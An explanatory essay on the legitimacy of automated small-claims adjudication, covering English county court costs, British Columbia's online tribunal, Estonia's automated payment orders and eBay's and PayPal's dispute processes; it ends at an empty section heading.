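# Automated Adjudication of Small Disputes and What Makes Its Verdicts Legitimate

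## Small disputes, automation and two meanings of legitimacy

Automated adjudication of small disputes uses software to run or take over the process by which a third party decides a low-value dispute about money, goods or services. Ordinary examples are an unpaid invoice, a parcel that never came, or a card charge the customer does not recognise. Courts in several countries accept such claims through websites, online marketplaces rule on complaints between buyers and sellers, and some arbitration bodies let language models draft decisions. The practice meets a need, because existing courts serve people with small claims rather badly. It also raises the question, older than computing, of why the losing side should accept the result.

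### What it costs to claim £400

Suppose a customer in England pays a joiner £400 for a table that never arrives, and the joiner refuses a refund. The customer can sue in the county court, which hears most civil claims in England and Wales. The government's fee guide, *Civil court fees (EX50)*, lists fees of £50 to issue the claim, £59 for a hearing and, if the joiner loses and still does not pay, £94 to send a bailiff. The customer has to pay these fees in advance, and together they come to £203, just over half the price of the table.

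Claiming also takes work. Under the official instructions in *Make a court claim for money*, the claimant calculates the interest, files the claim and waits for a reply. If the joiner disputes the debt, the claimant fills in a questionnaire and attends a compulsory telephone mediation of up to an hour, in which a neutral professional tries to bring the two sides to an agreement. If that fails, the claimant goes to a hearing. Small claims that reached trial between April and June 2026 took a median of 41 weeks to get there, according to the legal journalist Rose (2026) in *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. At the usual 8% a year, the customer earns about £25 in interest over that time.

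Nobody has a good measure of how many hours all this takes. Hughes and Vaughan, in *Towards quantifying the costs of civil, family, and tribunal (CFT) legal disputes*, a discussion paper for the Ministry of Justice, found that fewer than a tenth of the studies they reviewed had figures on the cost of using the justice system that went beyond simple description. They estimate the economic loss from lost working time at about £1.1 billion for cases issued in 2021, but this is only illustrative and includes family courts and tribunals. The later *Civil court users survey feasibility study* only tested whether a survey could collect such data. Any figure for one customer is therefore an assumption. A seemingly modest assumption of ten hours at £15 an hour gives £150.

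Li's *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation* sets out economists' simple rule for whether a rational claimant goes to court. Let J be the sum at stake, p the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning, and c the cost of litigating. The claimant drops the matter if p × J is no greater than c. For the table, c is £259 (£109 in fees plus £150 in time), so p has to exceed 65%. A winner can usually recover the fees, which raises the value of a win to £509 and lowers the threshold to 51%. But traders don't always comply with judgments. *Resolving Consumer Disputes* (ICF Consulting Services, 2018) surveyed 200 consumers who had used the courts, and they reported that traders had carried out 84% of the decisions in the consumer's favour. Allowing for that, the customer needs roughly a 61% chance on the merits to justify risking £259 for a net gain of £250. By the same arithmetic, a £100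 claim is never worth pursuing, because even a certain win costs more in time than it brings in.

Most small grievances therefore go nowhere. The Department for Business and Trade's *Consumer detriment survey 2024* found that seven in ten UK consumers had a negative experience with a purchase. In his speech *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, counts some 15 million disputes a year there. The county court received 571,250 claims in its busiest quarter on record, which would be about 2.3 million a year at that rate, and the ministry thinks claims over parking on private land probably drove the latest rise. Probably few of the other 13 million or so disputes stayed out of court because everyone was satisfied. Worse, Li notes, a trader who knows where the threshold lies can keep each customer's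 loss just below it.

### Who decides, and how much the software does

*Adjudication* means that a third party decides a dispute after both sides could put their case, and that the decision binds them. Mediation is not adjudication, because a mediator can only help the parties agree. *Alternative dispute resolution* (ADR) covers settling or deciding disputes outside the courts, for example by mediation, by an ombudsman, or by arbitration, in which a private decider issues a binding decision called an award. *Online dispute resolution* (ODR) covers settling or deciding disputes through online tools, with or without a human decider. These categories overlap. ODR can take place inside a court, as with the county court's web service, or outside one, as with a marketplace's complaints page. The marketplace also adjudicates only if both sides can put their case and the result actually binds them.

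Since ODR can have a human decider or none, we need a separate measure, the *degree of automation*. At the lowest degree, software only runs the procedure. The money claims website takes the customer's details and fee and passes the claim to the joiner, and a judge decides any dispute that reaches a hearing. At the middle degree, software drafts a decision that a human signs. For example, a complaints officer opens a file, finds a refusal letter written by a language model, changes a paragraph and sends it under their own name. At the highest degree, software decides alone. A marketplace's program checks the courier's tracking record, finds no delivery by the deadline and refunds the buyer without any employee seeing the case.

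The degree of automation does not depend on how advanced the technology is. The tracking check might be only ten lines of code, but it decides the dispute alone, while a very capable language model that only sorts incoming files leaves the decision to a person.

The middle degree is the hardest to define. Lord Briggs, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, doubted in a May 2026 speech, *AI and Civil Justice*, that a litigant still gets a human judge if the judge merely approves an AI's plan of action and reviews its draft. Vos worries instead that a judge who checks the machine's advice properly spends the time and money that the machine was meant to save. The middle degree therefore looks unstable, because a review quick enough to save much time or money effectively leaves the decision to the software.

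### Accepted and justified legitimacy

People use the word "legitimate" for two properties of a verdict. A verdict has *accepted legitimacy* when the people it affects think they ought to accept it. It has *justified legitimacy* when it deserves acceptance, whatever they think of it. The criteria for deserving acceptance are debatable, but the usual candidates are accuracy, proper notice and reasons, a real chance to contest the result, and a valid source of authority over the parties.

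A verdict can have either property without the other. Suppose the joiner took £400 from the customer and delivered nothing, and they take the dispute to a private website. The site courteously invites each to give an account, waits a day and orders a refund of £200. Both think half is about right, and the joiner pays. But the program never reads the accounts and simply halves every claim under £500, so the parties have accepted a verdict that did not merit acceptance. If a tribunal instead read the messages, heard the joiner's excuse, explained why it failed, ordered a full refund and allowed an appeal, its verdict would be justified even if the joiner rejected it as unfair and complained about it for years.

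This difference matters when reading the evidence, because satisfaction scores and user numbers measure acceptance, which depends heavily on who won. In *Resolving Consumer Disputes*, 90% of court users who won thought the process fair, against 53% of those who lost or had to compromise. Among ADR users the figures were 83% and 17%. Some of those who lost may have had good grounds for complaint, but an opinion survey cannot show whether they did.

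### Procedural fairness

Research on procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision is reached as distinct from who wins, suggests that people care about more than winning, so a forum may be able to satisfy even the losing side.

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this work with laboratory experiments, collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one design, students played a business game in which one team was accused of spying on its rival, and a mock tribunal tried the charge. Under the adversarial procedure, each side's own advocate chose and presented evidence. Under the inquisitorial procedure, an investigator working for the judge did so. Participants tended to rate the adversarial procedure as fairer whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing *process control*, which is power over what evidence and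 argument the decider hears, from *decision control*, which is power over the result. They argued that parties in a bitter dispute will hand decision control to a stranger if they keep process control. They reasoned that the parties know the facts of their own dealings best, so letting them present those facts should lead to a fairer division.

Tom Tyler, also a psychologist, studied the question outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. How fairly people thought the authorities had treated them shaped their view of those authorities more than whether they had got what they wanted. In later writing on courts, Tyler named four things that people look for: *voice*, a chance to tell their side before the decision; *neutrality*, which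 means consistent rules and no bias; *respect* for themselves and their rights; and *trustworthy motives*, which means a decider who sincerely tries to do right by them.

The two accounts differ on why voice matters. For Thibaut and Walker it is a means to a better result. Tyler thinks it also tells people that they count, and an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) supports this. Students gave their views on a work target before the experimenter set it, afterwards, or not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards, when nothing could change, rated it as fairer than those who had no say.

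The finding is both promising and worrying for automated forums. Software can easily provide a text box and a polite message, so it can give very large numbers of people something that feels like voice and respect. It can do this even when nothing they type affects the outcome, as on the imaginary website that halves every claim. Trustworthy motives are harder to imitate because a program has none, so the parties have to judge the motives of whoever built it and pays for it. Procedural fairness research is a good guide to what makes people accept a verdict, but a forum can meet many of its criteria and still fall well short of justified legitimacy. Experimenters have since tested directly how people react to machine verdicts.

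The British survey figures fit the theory only loosely. Losers in court were three times as likely as losers in ADR to call the process fair, which might reflect the value of a hearing before a judge. But court and ADR users were different people with different disputes, and ICF warns against comparing the two samples directly.

### The case for cheap verdicts, and the reply

The access-to-justice argument for automation starts from disputes like the one over the £400 table. The customer's realistic alternative to a machine's verdict is usually no verdict, so a careful judge is the wrong standard of comparison. If deciding a dispute costs less, smaller claims become worth pursuing, and people who now give up can get an answer. Vos adds that most people will accept a "rougher and readier solution" for a dispute about £50 than for one about millions, and expects them to prefer machines for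 minor disputes once they see the saving in time and money. Vos cites eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year, and argues that if millions of people are content with that, the formal courts should pay attention. This is an argument from accepted legitimacy, and it does not show that eBay's decisions are right. Vos also holds that human judges must stay central to final decisions that affect people's lives.

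Some evidence suggests that cheaper procedure brings in more cases. Li used 114,118 published judgments to compare the three Chinese cities that opened internet courts in 2017 and 2018 with cities that did not, and estimated a rise of about 1,695 cases per half year in each court's area, with no significant overall fall in quality. The rise was larger where lawyers represented a party, which counts against the hope that ordinary people acting alone would gain most. In Li's model, unless the saving to each side exceeds half of the defendant's costs, every extra lawsuit comes from a dispute that the parties would otherwise have settled. The estimates come from only three cities, all chosen as technology hubs, so they give limited support for a general conclusion.

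Briggs forecasts something much bigger, a "tsunami" of small and medium claims from people without lawyers. He argues that a free or cheap language model can turn a rambling account of a grievance into a formal claim that a court will accept. The model drafts the claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read and answer it, let alone decide it. The civil courts once ran an annual surplus of about £100 million, which might have paid for more staff, but it disappeared in the pandemic and has not returned. Extra public funding is unlikely while the criminal courts have their own backlog. Ministers also cannot simply raise fees to hold the claims back, and here Briggs cites the 2017 *UNISON* judgment, in which the Supreme Court struck down fees for employment tribunals. He concludes that courts will have to automate much of their own response, and calls how far that should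 go a "democratic question" for the public to settle.

The surge does not yet show clearly in the statistics. Claims under £500 rose by 21% in a year, to 245,000 in the quarter, but parking claims look like a better explanation than individuals using AI. The Law Gazette (2026) reports 82,000 defended claims in the same quarter, up 15%, and 12,000 trials, down 10%. Still, litigants' use of AI is spreading. In November 2026, a High Court judge let successful litigants without lawyers recover the £1,488 they had paid for an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026).

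Defendants have the same tools, and their use of them may matter more. Of the 368,000 judgments in that quarter, 94% were default judgments, which claimants win because the defendant did not respond. If language models helped even a tenth of those defendants to file a defence, the courts would have some 35,000 more contested cases every quarter, an increase of about two fifths. Longer queues would then make claiming more burdensome again and undo part of the gain from easier drafting.

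However, cheap decisions help only if they are sound. A customer who wrongly loses an automated case may be worse off than one who never claimed, because the wrong answer is now official. Errors also add up at scale. If 1% of the 60 million decisions eBay claims to make each year were wrong, that would be 600,000 wrong results, more than the number of new claims in the county court's record quarter.

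Existing low-cost schemes give some cause for worry, even though people run them. Which? (2025), the consumer association, warns that where several British ADR providers serve one sector, they may compete to attract businesses instead of ensuring fair outcomes for consumers, and that oversight is often weak. *Some Failings of Consumer ADR Policy* (2023) describes evaluation of these schemes as patchy, with results that are not always positive. Vos could fairly answer that judges err too, and that leaving someone with no remedy is also an error, though it goes unrecorded. That answer works if a rough system's mistakes fall at random, sometimes on the customer and sometimes on the joiner, but not if they tend to favour the repeat player, the company that appears in thousands of disputes and can help to shape the forum, because no single customer sees enough cases to notice.

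## Online filing, default decisions and Estonia's payment orders

Most small claims end before anyone weighs one side's account against the other's. In England and Wales, default judgments, which do not decide any disputed facts, outnumber trials by more than twenty to one. Many European countries also have the *payment order*, a fast court order to pay a debt. The order takes effect unless the debtor objects in time.

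Software suits both procedures because the result depends on whether a reply arrived before the deadline, which a program can check without understanding the case. Judging whether the joiner's excuse is true is far harder. Automation has therefore gone furthest in uncontested cases, and whether its results deserve acceptance depends largely on why the other side did not reply.

### A claim in British Columbia

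British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in July 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal. It is an independent public body funded by the province. It hears small claims of up to C$5,000, along with disputes about condominiums, road accidents, clubs and the sharing of intimate images.

Suppose the customer with the missing table lives in Vancouver and paid $700 for it. The customer starts with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous online questionnaire. Depending on the answers, it provides legal information, template letters to send to the joiner and, if those fail, the right claim form. The customer then files the claim and pays a fee, which is $25 lower online. The joiner must receive formal notice of the claim and respond by a deadline. Responding online is free.

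If the joiner responds, the two sides can try to settle on a confidential negotiation page. If they can't, a case manager on the tribunal's staff tries to bring them to an agreement, and the tribunal can turn any agreement into an enforceable order. The file only then goes to a tribunal member, who is an independent adjudicator. The member reads each side's uploaded evidence and arguments, usually decides in writing, and occasionally holds a video hearing. Courts can review the decision and enforce it like one of their own. Fees encourage settlement, since the tribunal usually refunds them after an agreement and charges extra for a decision.

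Here, software only runs the procedure. People wrote the questionnaire, and a person makes every binding decision, including default decisions. The table combines totals from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *About the CRT* with small-claims results from its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025).

| How the dispute ended | All disputes, July 2016 to March 2026 | Share | Share of small claims, April 2024 to March 2025 |
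|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or settled | 22,687 | 45% | 47% |
| Default decision | 11,357 | 23% | 22% |
| Final decision by a member | 11,957 | 24% | 23% |
| Refused, or closed for another reason | 4,331 | 9% | 8% |
| Total | 50,332 | | |

Fewer than one dispute in four ended with a ruling on both sides' arguments. Of the 23,314 disputes in which the tribunal imposed a result, 49% were defaults. Such outcomes have been more common in small claims over the long run. By March 2025, the tribunal had closed 9,723 small claims by default or because a party broke its rules, and 6,911 by a final decision.

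Withdrawn claims are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. In one month of 2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal counted 232 small claims withdrawn and only 22 formally settled. The tribunal explains that many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement, but some must simply give up. The same doubt applies to the tribunal's Solution Explorer, which people used 35,146 times in 2024/25. Only a quarter of those sessions led to a claim, which the tribunal takes as a sign that many users solved the problem themselves. Some probably did, but others may have looked at the form and decided that filing was not worth it for $700.

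If the joiner does not respond in time, the customer can ask for a default decision. A tribunal member then decides without hearing from the joiner and generally assumes that the joiner is liable. Nobody tests the customer's statement that the table never came. The tribunal has tried to get more respondents to answer, and the share of small claims decided by default fell from 39% in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25. It was 35% (190 of 548) in that one month of 2026, but a single month may reflect a batch of old files, so this is weak evidence that the trend has reversed.

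The queue of open small claims grew from 4,589 in March 2025 to 6,735 at the end of March 2026. New claims rose by 66% in three years. The average dispute took 150 days to close in 2022/23 and 277 days two years later, which the tribunal attributes to rising volumes and too few staff and members. An online form makes it much easier to bring a claim but does little to reduce the work of answering and deciding it, the imbalance Briggs fears in England.

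### The European platform that few traders answered

The European Union's Online Dispute Resolution platform, which opened to consumers in 2016, accepted complaints about online purchases made anywhere in the Union but had no power to decide them. It forwarded each complaint to the trader, and the two sides then had to agree on an alternative dispute resolution (ADR) body to handle the case. If they did not agree within 30 days, the complaint lapsed.

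A trader could therefore defeat a complaint by ignoring it. According to the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2024/3228, which closed the platform on 20 July 2025, only a minority of complaints drew any reply from the trader, and ADR bodies handled about 200 cases a year across the EU. British Columbia's tribunal, which serves a province of fewer than six million people, closed 6,928 disputes in 2024/25.

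The two differ in many ways, but their treatment of silence probably explains much of the gap. In British Columbia, a joiner who ignores the notice is likely to lose, so answering is worth the trouble. On the European platform, a trader who didn't reply won. Penalising silence makes a forum effective, but it also puts at risk people who had a good reason for not replying.

### Estonia's payment order, step by step

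Estonia also penalises parties who do not respond, and there software produces the resulting order. Since 2006, chapter 49 of the country's Code of Civil Procedure has provided for an expedited payment order. The limits and deadlines below come from the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, which summarises the Estonian rules as they stood in January 2025.

A phone company could use the payment order procedure to claim €600 from a customer, made up of €480 in unpaid bills and €120 in late-payment charges. The claim qualifies because it comes from a contract, the debt is due, the total is no more than €8,000 and the extra charges do not exceed the main debt. The procedure excludes, for example, claims against a bankrupt person and most claims that do not come from a contract.

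The company can apply only electronically, through the national e-File portal or directly from its own computers over the state's data-exchange network. Besides the basic details of the claim, it enters short descriptions of what happened and of the evidence it could produce in a lawsuit. It does not have to attach the bills.

Every application for a payment order in the country goes to the Estonian Courts' *Payment Orders Department* in Haapsalu. The court has ten working days to decide on the application, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*. It refuses a claim of the wrong kind, an application that does not meet the formal requirements, or one whose debtor it cannot notify. A claim counts as clearly unfounded only if the facts the company describes could not support it in law, so the court does not decide whether those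 facts are true.

If the application passes, the court sends the customer a proposal for payment. The customer has 15 days to object, or 30 if the court sent the proposal abroad. The proposal comes with an objection form, but the customer can object in another format and need not give reasons.

If the customer objects, the case ends if the company asked for that in advance. Otherwise it becomes an ordinary lawsuit, which counts as filed on the day the company applied. The customer can also object to only part of the claim. Someone who accepts the €480 but contests the €120 will get a payment order for €480, and the court will hear the rest as a lawsuit.

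If the customer neither pays nor objects, the court issues a payment order for the full €600, which the company can enforce like a judgment. The customer then has 15 days to appeal, or 30 if abroad, and only on narrow grounds. One is that the proposal failed to arrive in time through no fault of the customer, but this applies only if the court used neither electronic delivery nor personal delivery against a signature. The others are that something beyond the customer's control prevented an objection, that the case broke the procedure's rules, or that the claim was clearly unfounded. Having already paid the bill is not, by itself, one of these grounds, so the customer needed to raise it within the first 15 days.

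Officials and software share this work. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, the Estonian Ministry of Justice (2022) described a system that tracks deadlines, generates every document and sends it out without a signature, while court officials run the proceedings and partly check debtors' addresses by hand. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes much the same arrangement as of March 2026. A computer generates the payment orders and issues them automatically from the information the parties supply, while people control certain steps, such as deciding whether the court has jurisdiction and making sure the debtor has received the documents.

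Estonia's payment order procedure is highly automated, but it is hardly adjudication, because the program does not weigh a phone company's version of events against its customer's. If the customer objects, there are two versions to compare, and the case leaves the procedure and goes to a judge.

Külli Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, reports that courts finished 33,934 payment-order cases over debts in 2025, in an average of 60 days. They granted 21,451 of them (63%), moved 7,497 (22%) to a lawsuit, dismissed 750 (2%) and closed 4,236 (12%) for other reasons. In the same year, district courts decided 3,222 civil cases on the merits, in an average of 385 days. The courts granted between six and seven payment orders on debts for every civil case decided on the merits.

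### The "robot judge"

Outside Estonia, many people know the country's courts for a proposed "robot judge", described in the Wired article "Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court? Estonia Thinks So" of 25 March 2019. According to the article, the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design it for disputes of less than €7,000. The two sides would upload their documents, the AI would rule, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. Wired described the project as being in its early stages, with a pilot on contract disputes likely later that year.

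The plan was soon retold as fact. By June 2019 the legal publisher LexisNexis Canada was carrying a piece by Tara Vasdani titled "From Estonian AI Judges to Robot Mediators in Canada, U.K.", which implied that the judges were already at work. Legal scholarship later cited the piece. *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*, by the Estonian judge Härmand (2023), cites it only for a Canadian pilot scheme and does not repeat the claim about Estonia. At the time, Estonian courts used two AI tools, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal data from judgments, and neither decided cases. Härmand's Google search for "robot judge" returned 58.9 million results in January 2023 and 36.5 million two months later. These counts are plainly unreliable, but the phrase had certainly spread.

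The ministry responded on 16 February 2022, almost three years after the article. It called the article misleading and denied that the Estonian public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry knows best what it commissioned, and nobody has produced a working robot judge, but the denial is a little too sweeping. In the same statement, the ministry wrote that it planned to automate payment orders and that the procedure could become "autonomous" in the future. Villu Kõve, the chief justice of the Supreme Court, had also said in 2020 that AI might handle some standard matters entirely, with people stepping in only for disputes or appeals. A likely explanation is that a plan to automate payment orders was mistaken for a plan to build a robot judge at some point between the officials and the printed article, though that is a guess.

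The robot judge described in Wired would have read both sides' documents and settled contested facts. The payment order, which had existed for 13 years by then, requires no documents and stops as soon as the facts are contested. Readers who mistook the payment order for the robot judge would wrongly conclude that Estonia had automated the hardest part of judging rather than one of the easiest.

Estonia's later plans come closer to the headline but still fall short of it. The Judicial Development Plan for 2024 to 2030, as the Oxford Institute describes it, has two phases. In the first, courts use AI for routine work such as translation, transcription and document handling, with some help in drafting. In the second, AI manages simpler procedures, analyses evidence and drafts decisions, especially in standardised cases, while judges keep final responsibility. That would be the middle degree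 of automation, with the weakness that Briggs and Vos have each pointed out. Little of it existed in July 2025, when the ministry's project manager for judicial reform said that tailor-made AI tools were still at a very early stage. In June 2026 the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed an act to speed up court proceedings. Its published summary covers simpler handling of clear-cut cases, more specialised judges and civil court fees about 50% higher on average, but does not mention automated judging.

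### Silence without notice

People fail to answer a claim for different reasons. Some accept that they owe the money, some have a defence but do not recognise it or fear the cost of a lawsuit, and some never saw the claim. A default decision or an automatic payment order treats all of them as if they had agreed.

In 2024/25 British Columbia's tribunal ruled on 83 requests to cancel a default or non-compliance decision and granted 73, generally because the respondent had not received the notice. Those 73 equal about 7% of the 1,097 such decisions it made that year, although some of the requests probably concerned earlier ones. The true share of people who lost without knowing about the claim is likely to be higher, because the figure leaves out anyone who never asked. The tribunal accepts this risk for the sake of access. Its rules on delivering notices are looser than the courts', which spares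 the customer the expense of formal delivery to the joiner but makes it more likely that the joiner hears nothing. Cancelling a bad default afterwards is a reasonable remedy if people find out in time and know that they can ask.

Estonia's rules are stricter in that a debtor who received the proposal electronically cannot appeal on the ground that it arrived too late, and must show instead that something beyond their control prevented them from objecting. This makes sense if electronic delivery proves that someone opened the message, but much less if a court counts a message as delivered when it reaches an account the debtor rarely checks.

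This is why it matters that officials still handle addresses and delivery. Härmand points out that the European Court of Justice treats proper delivery of the claim as part of the right to a defence. In an automatic procedure, delivery is nearly all of that right, because the debtor's only protection is the chance to object. If Estonia made payment orders fully autonomous, as the ministry once suggested, the address check would be the riskiest step to automate. A program that matched a debtor to an old address would produce a procedurally regular order against someone who knew nothing about it.

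### Silence with a defence

Even a debtor who reads the proposal may have good reason not to object. Suppose the customer thinks the €120 in late-payment charges is unlawful, and assume that losing a lawsuit over it would add €200 in fees. If the customer's chance of winning is p, objecting is worthwhile only if 120 × p is greater than 200 × (1 − p), which means p must be above about 63%. A customer who thinks the odds are even will sensibly pay a charge that may well be unlawful. The company might drop the dispute instead of suing over €120, but the customer cannot rely on that. This is the debtor's counterpart to Li's threshold for claimants, and companies that file in bulk can exploit it in the same way.

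The European Court of Justice recognised this problem in 2012, in a Spanish case called *Banco Español de Crédito*. A bank had applied for a payment order on a car loan with very high late-payment interest, and the borrower had not objected. The court held that national judges must be able to examine such a term for unfairness on their own initiative, even when the consumer stays silent. It reasoned that consumers might not object because, among other reasons, the deadline is short, a lawsuit would cost too much compared with the debt, they don't know their rights, or the creditor's application contains little information.

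Kalamees and Sein (2020) evaluated Estonia's payment-order procedure against the European court's rulings. They note that courts usually assess no substantial evidence in these cases and that creditors use the procedure very often against consumers. A court that sees only a two-line description of a loan agreement cannot check whether the agreement's terms are fair.

Estonian judges eventually reached the same conclusion about consumer credit. The courts and the payment orders department agreed to stop processing these claims for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. Härmand, by then head of the civil division at Harju District Court, said that a court must check whether the lender followed responsible lending rules, and that the payment-order procedure gives it no way to do so. Too many of the loans had gone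 to people who should never have received them. "In principle, we're just creating more debtors", Härmand said. The orders had been issued quickly and by the correct procedure, but many had probably enforced debts that a judge with the full file would have reduced or rejected.

Lenders object that the change hurts the people it should protect. In ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, Virkebau, the head of a company that brings such claims, says that a lawsuit costs the debtor about 20 times as much in fees as a payment order and that the debt remains afterwards. This objection is fair for borrowers who owe the full sum but weak for those whose loans were unlawful, because a lawsuit gives them their first real chance of paying less.

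The figures for 2025 suggest that many lenders have so far not gone on to sue. New payment-order cases fell by 34%, or roughly 16,000, and Luha attributes the drop in completed cases to consumer credit. Other civil cases rose by only 6.5%, or about 2,300. Some lenders may be waiting for the law to settle, and others may have sold the debts or written them off. But part of the gap is probably claims that were worth filing only when nobody checked the contract.

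The lenders suggest adding clear automatic checks on whether a loan was responsible. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, wants to reform the procedure so that lenders cannot use it to collect on loans they issued improperly. In January 2026 the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026) published an analysis of what EU law requires courts to check on their own initiative in these cases: whether the standard terms are unfair, and whether the lender properly assessed the borrower's ability to repay.

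Software could probably do part of that work. A program can confirm that a lender checked the borrower's income and existing debts before paying out the loan, if the records exist and the court can see them. Standard terms are harder to judge, but they are the same in thousands of contracts, so a judge could rule on a lender's template once and let the program apply the ruling to every claim based on it. Judges could then focus on the conduct of lenders that file many claims.

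Any such check, however, would rely on data that the creditors themselves submit. Under a regulation dated 26 October 2025, the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs can bar a company that has submitted false or incomplete data from filing claims directly from its own computers for three years. The penalty gives bulk filers a reason to be careful, but it works only if somebody notices the error. Most debtors in this procedure never reply, so the court will often have nobody to point it out.

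## How online marketplaces decide disputes and move the money

A judgment obliges the joiner to pay £400, but if the joiner ignores it, the creditor has to pay for enforcement. The same is true of an Estonian payment order. Online marketplaces seldom have this problem because the buyer's payment usually passes through the company that decides the dispute.

### Control of the money and the account

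Suppose the customer found the joiner on a marketplace and paid the £400 there. If the marketplace has not yet paid the joiner, it can send the money back. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that buyers in China overwhelmingly pay the platform by bank debit or mobile wallet, so they have to get any refund from the platform.

If the seller already has the money, the marketplace can try to recover it. In 2009 eBay announced that when a seller did not answer a complaint, it would generally refund the buyer and then seek to reclaim the sum from the seller, according to ChannelX (2009), a trade news site for online sellers. Some companies also withhold money from sellers. Fortune (2012) described an eBay seller who had stopped selling until PayPal, the payment company eBay then owned, lifted a hold on her account. Pinduoduo, a Chinese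 marketplace for cheap goods, withholds payments from merchants it judges to have fallen short of customers' expectations, according to The Standard's *PDD ordered to fix refund policy*.

The marketplace also controls the seller's account, so it can lower the seller's search ranking, restrict the account, or close it. A joiner with five years of good reviews on one site would lose far more from a suspension than from a £400 refund, and so has a reason to comply even when the verdict seems wrong.

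This makes enforcing a verdict almost free, whether the verdict is right or wrong. A joiner who did deliver the table and still lost the £400 could in principle sue the customer for the price, but would face the county court's fees, delays and risk of losing. A marketplace's decision is rarely final in law, but for sums this small it usually ends the matter in practice.

### A missing table on eBay

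The steps below come from eBay's *Get help with an item that hasn't arrived*, on the company's Irish site. Details vary by country.

The customer has 30 days from the estimated delivery date to report the table missing. On the form, the customer chooses a refund or the item and can add a message to the joiner. The joiner then has three business days to give a delivery update, offer a replacement or refund the money. A joiner who agrees to a refund has two business days to issue it, and the money usually arrives three to five business days later. If the joiner hasn't solved the problem within those first three days, the customer can ask eBay to step in and decide.

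When Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel published *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* in 2014, eBay promised that decision within 48 hours. If it still does, a customer whose joiner never replies could have the £400 back in about two weeks without paying a fee. But the guarantee covers only the price and the original postage. In Del Duca and colleagues' example, where a phone's faulty battery starts a fire, the buyer can recover the price of the phone this way but has to go to court for the damage to the house.

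Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute systems from 2003 to 2011, explains why eBay charges no fee to resolve disputes in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017). It is hard to persuade anyone to pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute, so eBay covers the cost and counts on earning it back from buyers who keep shopping. Charging no fee removes most of the cost that, in Li's model, keeps small claims out of court.

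On eBay, the losing side can appeal within 30 days but needs new information. For a buyer, that could be a police report or proof that the courier went to the wrong address. eBay normally gives its final decision within 48 hours.

In Rule's original design, buyers ticked boxes and software wrote their first message, because angry buyers tended to open with insults and the conversation rarely recovered. Sellers, who had more to lose from a quarrel, could write freely. Buyers can now write an optional message, which gives them more of what Tyler calls voice, but a courier's scan probably settles more of these cases than anything either side writes.

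### What counts as delivery

The table shows what happens when an eBay buyer reports a missing item. It combines eBay's Irish rules with its British and Australian seller pages, and the last row is an inference from them.

| What the tracking record shows | Likely result | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to the buyer's postcode | The request closes automatically within 24 hours. The seller keeps the money after posting on time and uploading the tracking before the estimated delivery date | The buyer can ask eBay to step in before the request closes, or appeal with new evidence |
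| No tracking | The buyer gets a refund | The seller can appeal with tracking that shows the buyer had the item before the case closed |
| Delivery to a wrong address within the buyer's postcode | The request closes as if the parcel had arrived | The buyer needs to object in time, or appeal with proof of the wrong delivery |
| Delivery to a different postcode | The buyer probably gets a refund, because nothing shows that the item reached them | The seller can appeal with new evidence |

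The result depends on whether a courier recorded a delivery, not on whether the customer has the table. The two usually match, but a joiner who delivers the table by van has no courier's record and will probably lose. A British postcode commonly covers several neighbouring addresses, so a parcel left three doors away would still pass the check. A customer who is on holiday when the 24 hours run out may lose by default.

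A buyer who typed the wrong address has a weaker case. eBay suggests asking the seller to cancel the order or, if the parcel has already shipped, trying to collect it from that address.

These rules are crude but easy to learn. A seller can avoid nearly all the risk by paying for tracked delivery, which for a £20 parcel is cheaper for everyone than investigating who is telling the truth.

### PayPal and the bank behind the card

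A customer who paid through PayPal could use PayPal's own scheme instead. Under terms that PayPal (2026) updated in January, the company decides claims "in its sole discretion", and its first decision is final unless the buyer brings new or compelling information. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, a buyer has 180 days from payment to report a missing item, then 20 days to turn the dispute into a claim before PayPal closes it. PayPal may refund the buyer temporarily and later take the money back.

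eBay and PayPal treat evidence differently. On ConductAtlas's reading, a seller can defeat a not-received claim at PayPal with proof of either shipment or delivery. If so, a customer whose table disappeared in the courier's depot could get a refund from eBay but not from PayPal.

A buyer can also go outside both companies by requesting a *chargeback*, in which the bank that issued the buyer's card reverses the payment. Redo's *What PayPal Seller Protection covers and where it stops*, a guide from a company that sells services to merchants, explains that the bank decides the case and PayPal only passes it along and collects a fee. PayPal's terms do not let a buyer pursue a claim and a chargeback at the same time, and a buyer who goes to the bank first cannot use PayPal's scheme afterward.

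The bank may disagree with the marketplace. Under its *Payment Dispute Seller Protections*, eBay will generally not reclaim the money from a seller who has already won an eBay case on the same complaint. So the customer could lose on eBay but win at the bank, leaving the joiner with the £400 and eBay with the loss. Chargebacks give buyers who paid by card a second decision from outside the marketplace, whereas sellers can defend a chargeback but cannot start one.

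### The 60 million disputes

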